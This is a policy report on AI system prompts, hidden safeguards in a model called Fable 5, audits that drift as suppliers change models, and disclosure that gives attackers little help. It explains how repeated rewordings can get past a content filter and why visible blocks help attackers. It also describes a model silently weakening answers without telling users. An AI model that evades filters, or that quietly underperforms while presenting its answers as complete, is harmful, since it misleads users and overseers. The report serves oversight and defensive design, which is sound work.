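| Instructions in the same prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Be concise, and be long or thorough | 286 |
| Avoid lists, and use lists, tables or similar formatting | 116 |
| Ask clarifying questions, and don't ask | 85 |
| Follow a safety policy, and produce unrestricted content | 15 |

These counts don't prove that the prompts contradict themselves, because a prompt can sensibly include instructions to be brief in chat and thorough in reports. But before adding another instruction to be brief, an engineer should look for any instruction to be thorough and test the two together. An outsider can't do this with a published prompt that leaves out most of the text.

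### Fable 5's invisible safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it limited the model's help with developing advanced language models. Users could see when Anthropic sent flagged biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, but it hid the limits on AI development. The system card disclosed that these safeguards would "limit effectiveness" and that users would not be told.

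The policy was therefore public, but users couldn't tell when it applied to them. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't know whether Fable 5 had failed at the task or Anthropic had limited the model's performance. Someone comparing models on such tasks could have published a false result, and a programmer could have lost days looking for a mistake in their own code.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a "huge outcry" and reproduces Anthropic's explanation. The company said it had wanted to release the model quickly, and that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It reasoned that it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives. On June 11 it called this choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologized and promised to make the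 safeguards visible. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing such requests altogether.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. If each rewording of a forbidden request has a 5% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who makes 45 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success. The attacker knows immediately which attempt worked if blocks are visible, but otherwise must work out which of the 45 answers are good, and that is hard for someone without expertise.

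But honest users are just as confused, and they can't report a false positive they can't see. The company therefore loses much of the evidence it needs to check whether false positives are "very few". An operator can slow attackers in other ways, such as limiting repeated attempts from one account.

Under the new policy, users see a notice every time a flagged request goes to another model. API customers' flagged requests stop unless they have set up fallback, and Anthropic announced that these customers would get a reason with each refusal.

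The pharmacy should never weaken an answer without telling the customer. A parent who is refused an answer about a dose can ring a pharmacist, but a parent who gets a vague answer may think it is complete.

### When the supplier changes the system

A business that rents a model also depends on what its supplier discloses. If the supplier changes the model or its filters after the business has paid for an audit of its system, the audit no longer describes the system in use, and the business may not know. New York City, for example, lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, and a supplier could change the model in that time.

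In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit stays accurate for that long. Language models from five companies decided how much to invest in a startup. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied. In September 2025, a dated version of GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later, the same version name and an identical prompt produced a gap of €12,966. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared.

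Facchini tested nine such effects, and together they changed more than chance would explain. But no single effect changed significantly by the strictest test, so the size of the fall in the university gap is uncertain. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the gap had barely moved, which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary variation.

Three of the four models from 2025 were no longer available in the same way. DeepSeek's replacement shows why auditors can't assume an old audit still applies. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to founders who got money would have reported an improvement, because the gap between elite and other universities fell from €30,435 to €9,403. But the gap in the share of founders who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

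A model's behavior can change while its version name stays the same. Of the suppliers in the study, only Anthropic promises without restrictions that a named version will not change, but this promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Filters and defaults are what operators change through overrides. After an interruption in June, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1 under the same name and with the same weights, but with a new safety filter. A customer's earlier test of how often its requests were refused might have been out of date that day.

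Customers can't count on much warning before a supplier changes or withdraws a model. Facchini reviewed the public documents of six suppliers and found that none of their contracts guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. OpenAI and Mistral had a stated policy of giving six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, but each gave three months in the case Facchini could check. One person coded the documents with an AI's help, and large customers may have negotiated better terms in private.

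Old audits remain somewhat useful. Elite founders had an advantage in all 16 runs, across every company and date, so an auditor could still have used the 2025 results to decide what to look for. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the supplier announces a change, instead of once a year, and labeling every answer with the model version that produced it.

Suppliers could return a configuration number that changes whenever they alter the prompt, filters or default settings, similar to the one the pharmacy stamps on each conversation. The version alone would not reveal a new filter. With the configuration number, customers would know when to test again without learning what the filter looks for.

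Until suppliers do this, customers have to detect changes themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that customers write down what the system must do, test each kind of risk separately, and block any update that fails. In one example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every data file correctly and have no security failures. The researchers tried this by hand on 25 programming tasks with several Claude models. A database function that passed every test one day failed one test the next day, although the model's name was the same. They suspect an unannounced update, but with only three to five runs per task, the failure could have been chance.

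Such a check can block a new version that the customer chooses to adopt, but a silent update is already live when the test fails, so the customer also needs a fallback. The pharmacy could ask its assistant 50 fixed questions about doses every morning and send its own customers to the telephone line if any answer is wrong. Its contract should also require advance notice of planned changes and same-day notice of emergency ones.

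### Disclosure that gives attackers little help

Withholding a prompt doesn't keep it secret for long. Many prompts include an instruction not to reveal them, yet most of the 407 prompts in *Configuration, Not Conscience* came from leaks or reconstructions. An operator should write every prompt as if it will become public, and keep passwords and detailed filter rules out of it. Publishing such a prompt gives attackers little they couldn't get anyway. But the model never sees a filter's threshold or a list of phrases the filter misses, so it can't leak them, and the pharmacy could make an attacker's work much easier by publishing either.

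For the looser filter on the children's medicines page, the chain could divide the information like this.

| Audience | What the chain shares | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who gets a refusal | That a filter blocked the question, a broad reason and a pharmacist's number | The score and the words that raised it |
| All customers | A dated notice of the change | The threshold |
| A clinic that uses the assistant on its own website | Advance notice, the new configuration number and the test results | The threshold and the failed test questions |
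| A regulator or outside auditor | The complete record, in confidence | Customers' identities, unless the law requires them |

The public notice can be short:

> November 3, 2026: The assistant now answers more questions on our children's medicines page. If it can't answer yours, it will tell you and give you a pharmacist's phone number.

A reason code is a short label that comes with each refusal, such as "possible self-harm", "outside this service" or "technical fault". Reason codes would have helped the Reuters reporters who tested Grok, who often couldn't tell whether a filter or an ordinary error had stopped a request. The labels should stay broad, because a code that identified the offending phrase would show people what to reword. If a customer may be suicidal, the app should show a crisis line number instead of just a label.

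Confidential access is appropriate for details that are dangerous to publish. Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before release and that the public learn only whether a product passed. But a certificate for one prompt can be out of date the next day. The certificate should therefore identify the configuration the auditors reviewed and expire after any change that could affect safety. If every edit counted, the pharmacy, with 30 overrides a year, would need a review about every 12 days, so corrections to opening hours should be exempt. The auditors should test the assistant as well as read its prompt.

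If the chain also publishes the log fingerprint it emails to its auditor every evening, a regulator can check the records for tampering too, and attackers learn nothing useful about the filter.
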